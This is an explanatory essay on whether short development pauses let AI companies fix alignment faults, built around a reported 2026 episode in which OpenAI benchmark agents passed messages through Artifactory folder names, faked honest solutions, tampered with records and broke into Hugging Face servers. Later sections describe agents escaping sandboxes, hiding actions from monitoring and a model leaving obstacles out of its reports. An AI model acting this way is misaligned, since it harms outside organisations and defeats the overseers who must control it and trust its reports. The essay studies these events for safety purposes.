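A year of near-human-level AI helps with iteration only to the extent that developers spend it fixing the problems they find. People disagree about how well those fixes will hold in stronger systems, but developers have to make them first. If a developer finds that its model cheats and releases it anyway, the developer has learned little and its users get a model that cheats. If the developer blocks only the trick it saw, the model may find another, and nobody has learned why the model cheats.

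In his 2025 exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky pointed out that Sonnet's cheating on coding tests had not led to a worldwide pause while people looked for better techniques. He wrote that researchers who look for every problem and wait for tested solutions would exist only in "an impossible pollyanna society".

Shlegeris replied that he was claiming only that gradual progress would allow careful researchers to iterate. He expected AI companies to be "wildly more reckless" than those researchers. Both men could be right. Yudkowsky added that if a couple more years of careful testing would produce a solution, people might be able to gain those years through measures less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. He doubted that the extra years would be enough.

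### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its computers, but it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. It had also put the agents in separate sandboxes without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to one research model that the company never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took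 part.

Many of the agents had a task they probably couldn't do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for workarounds. They all had access to Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages, and they discovered they could leave messages in its folder names.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so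 hundreds of them began faking an honest solution or tampering with the records. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents took part. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack served no purpose, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents were trying to beat.

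Some agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but noted that it might still lead to a solution. Another hesitated over whether the attack was allowed, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

The two investigations differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI says agents looking for solutions online were a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Protecting the answers better would remove one temptation, but an agent that wants to fool its grader would still have a reason to break into anything that might reveal how the grading works.

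### Six weeks of warnings

According to the chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had come across the same behaviour several times before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
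| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory out of action, and signs that agents had gained administrator access to it | Staff took it offline, blocked the known routes and removed the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | No new finding | Hacking tests resumed, and agents had a new message board the next day |
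| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Staff stopped ExploitGym and, on 20 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The staff who responded in June knew about the message board two weeks before the attack, and they let the test continue. In fairness, a network scan is not very alarming during a test of hacking skill. The leaders who handled the July outage most needed the warning, but it had not reached them, and they still didn't understand what the message board meant.

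OpenAI's hasty patch in July closed the holes in Artifactory, but the model had already learned to look for holes. In some training tasks, agents had got round a restriction and earned a reward for it, and OpenAI later found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. The responders dealt with the break-in but did not look for its cause in the training or change it, so the same model found other holes when the tests resumed.

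Stopping also took longer than OpenAI reported. By 23 July, the company had said that it had shut down every use of that family of models, but it then found another copy running on 29 July.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes, cut back internet access and extended automated monitoring of its models' reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But a monitoring tool raised an alert in June, and people decided not to act on it.

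A new rule about what staff do after an alert may therefore matter more than the monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity behind any of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also setting thresholds in advance for when misbehaviour during training calls for immediate containment, a correction during the run or a correction before the next run.

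OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that the models themselves have improved. OpenAI used the incident to build a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. That is a big change in a few weeks, but OpenAI designed the test with this failure in mind. Astra still attacked outside targets in some of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations.

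Outsiders have not checked the repairs thoroughly. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They could therefore confirm a good deal about what the agents did, but not why OpenAI failed to stop them.

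METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, the step the July responders skipped.

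### The pauses of August and September

After linking its agents to the attack, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It then let the work resume one task at a time. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

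Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training runs on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Some of this smaller work was what supporters of iteration would want from a pause, since OpenAI was testing its safeguards and the models' behaviour before going further. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

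At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In September another of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, and this time it looked for faults that had not yet caused an incident. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the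 flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

The models now train without internet access. But on 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

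### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished update planned for release in October, after finding an alignment fault. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It isn't clear how far OpenAI had fixed the faults. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is close to one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to shelve the earlier version. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be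 better than the shelved version.

The new model, which followed OpenAI's pause to make repairs, also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. This makes it harder to check. thezvi argues that OpenAI is therefore losing ground even though the scores stayed level, because the tests are becoming less reliable while the models become more capable.

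### Two weeks out of four months

Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so a two-week pause is about an eighth of a doubling. If the whole field stopped for that long, models' time horizons at the end of the pause would be about 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been:

*2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09, and 1 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 0.92*

The 11-day pause in September lasted about a tenth of a doubling time, and the gap between shelving GPT-6.1 and releasing GPT-6.2 lasted a little under half of one. But the field didn't stop, since each pause delayed part of one company's work and its competitors could carry on.

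A short pause can still be useful if the repair is quick. Two weeks is long enough to rebuild a sandbox or run several rounds of small-scale experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, but not to retrain a large model from scratch. Developers who allow themselves only two weeks will tend to repair what surrounds the model, such as its sandbox and monitors, and put off fixing much of the model's own behaviour until the next version.

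### Pressure to carry on

On the day OpenAI announced the August pause, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A developer that expects others to reach the same capabilities soon may think a long pause would give up its lead without making the world much safer.

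Financial competition also discourages developers from stopping to fix problems. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It advertised that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg describes the two companies as being in a "heated battle" for business customers.

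Anthropic had already dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if two developers are close together and both follow this rule, neither has to stop, however bad the fault. Developers are also likely to be close together when the race is fastest.

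Governments could remove that difficulty by making everyone stop at once. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* said in early 2026 that governments were not meeting the challenge, and called this perhaps the best argument for a pause. But it also said that a pause was not feasible and that governments might not use the time wisely. In September Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The accord he signed with six technology companies the same day provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

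### "An extra year or two"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a larger slowdown in his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two", in which time horizons would double three to six times at the recent pace. Developers could use that time to train several generations of large models and change how each is trained, instead of spending a fortnight on patches.

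Amodei set out three steps:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. The companies coordinate on how fast they advance.
3. Governments cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI. Embedded evaluators could help with the problem Wijk and colleagues faced, because they might see a warning in May instead of reconstructing it in August. But they would slow development only if the company gave them the power to stop a run or stopped one at their request.

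The slowdown depends on the other two steps, which need rivals and governments to agree. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can stop by itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but not that it would stop for a year while its competitors kept going.

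Yudkowsky's doubts about a couple of extra years would apply to this proposal too. The essay on the four graphs is more hopeful about the technical work, but its author expects progress to take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. If he is right, extra time is more valuable the more rounds developers complete in it. OpenAI did not complete a single round in the six weeks between the first sighting of the message board and the attack on Hugging Face.
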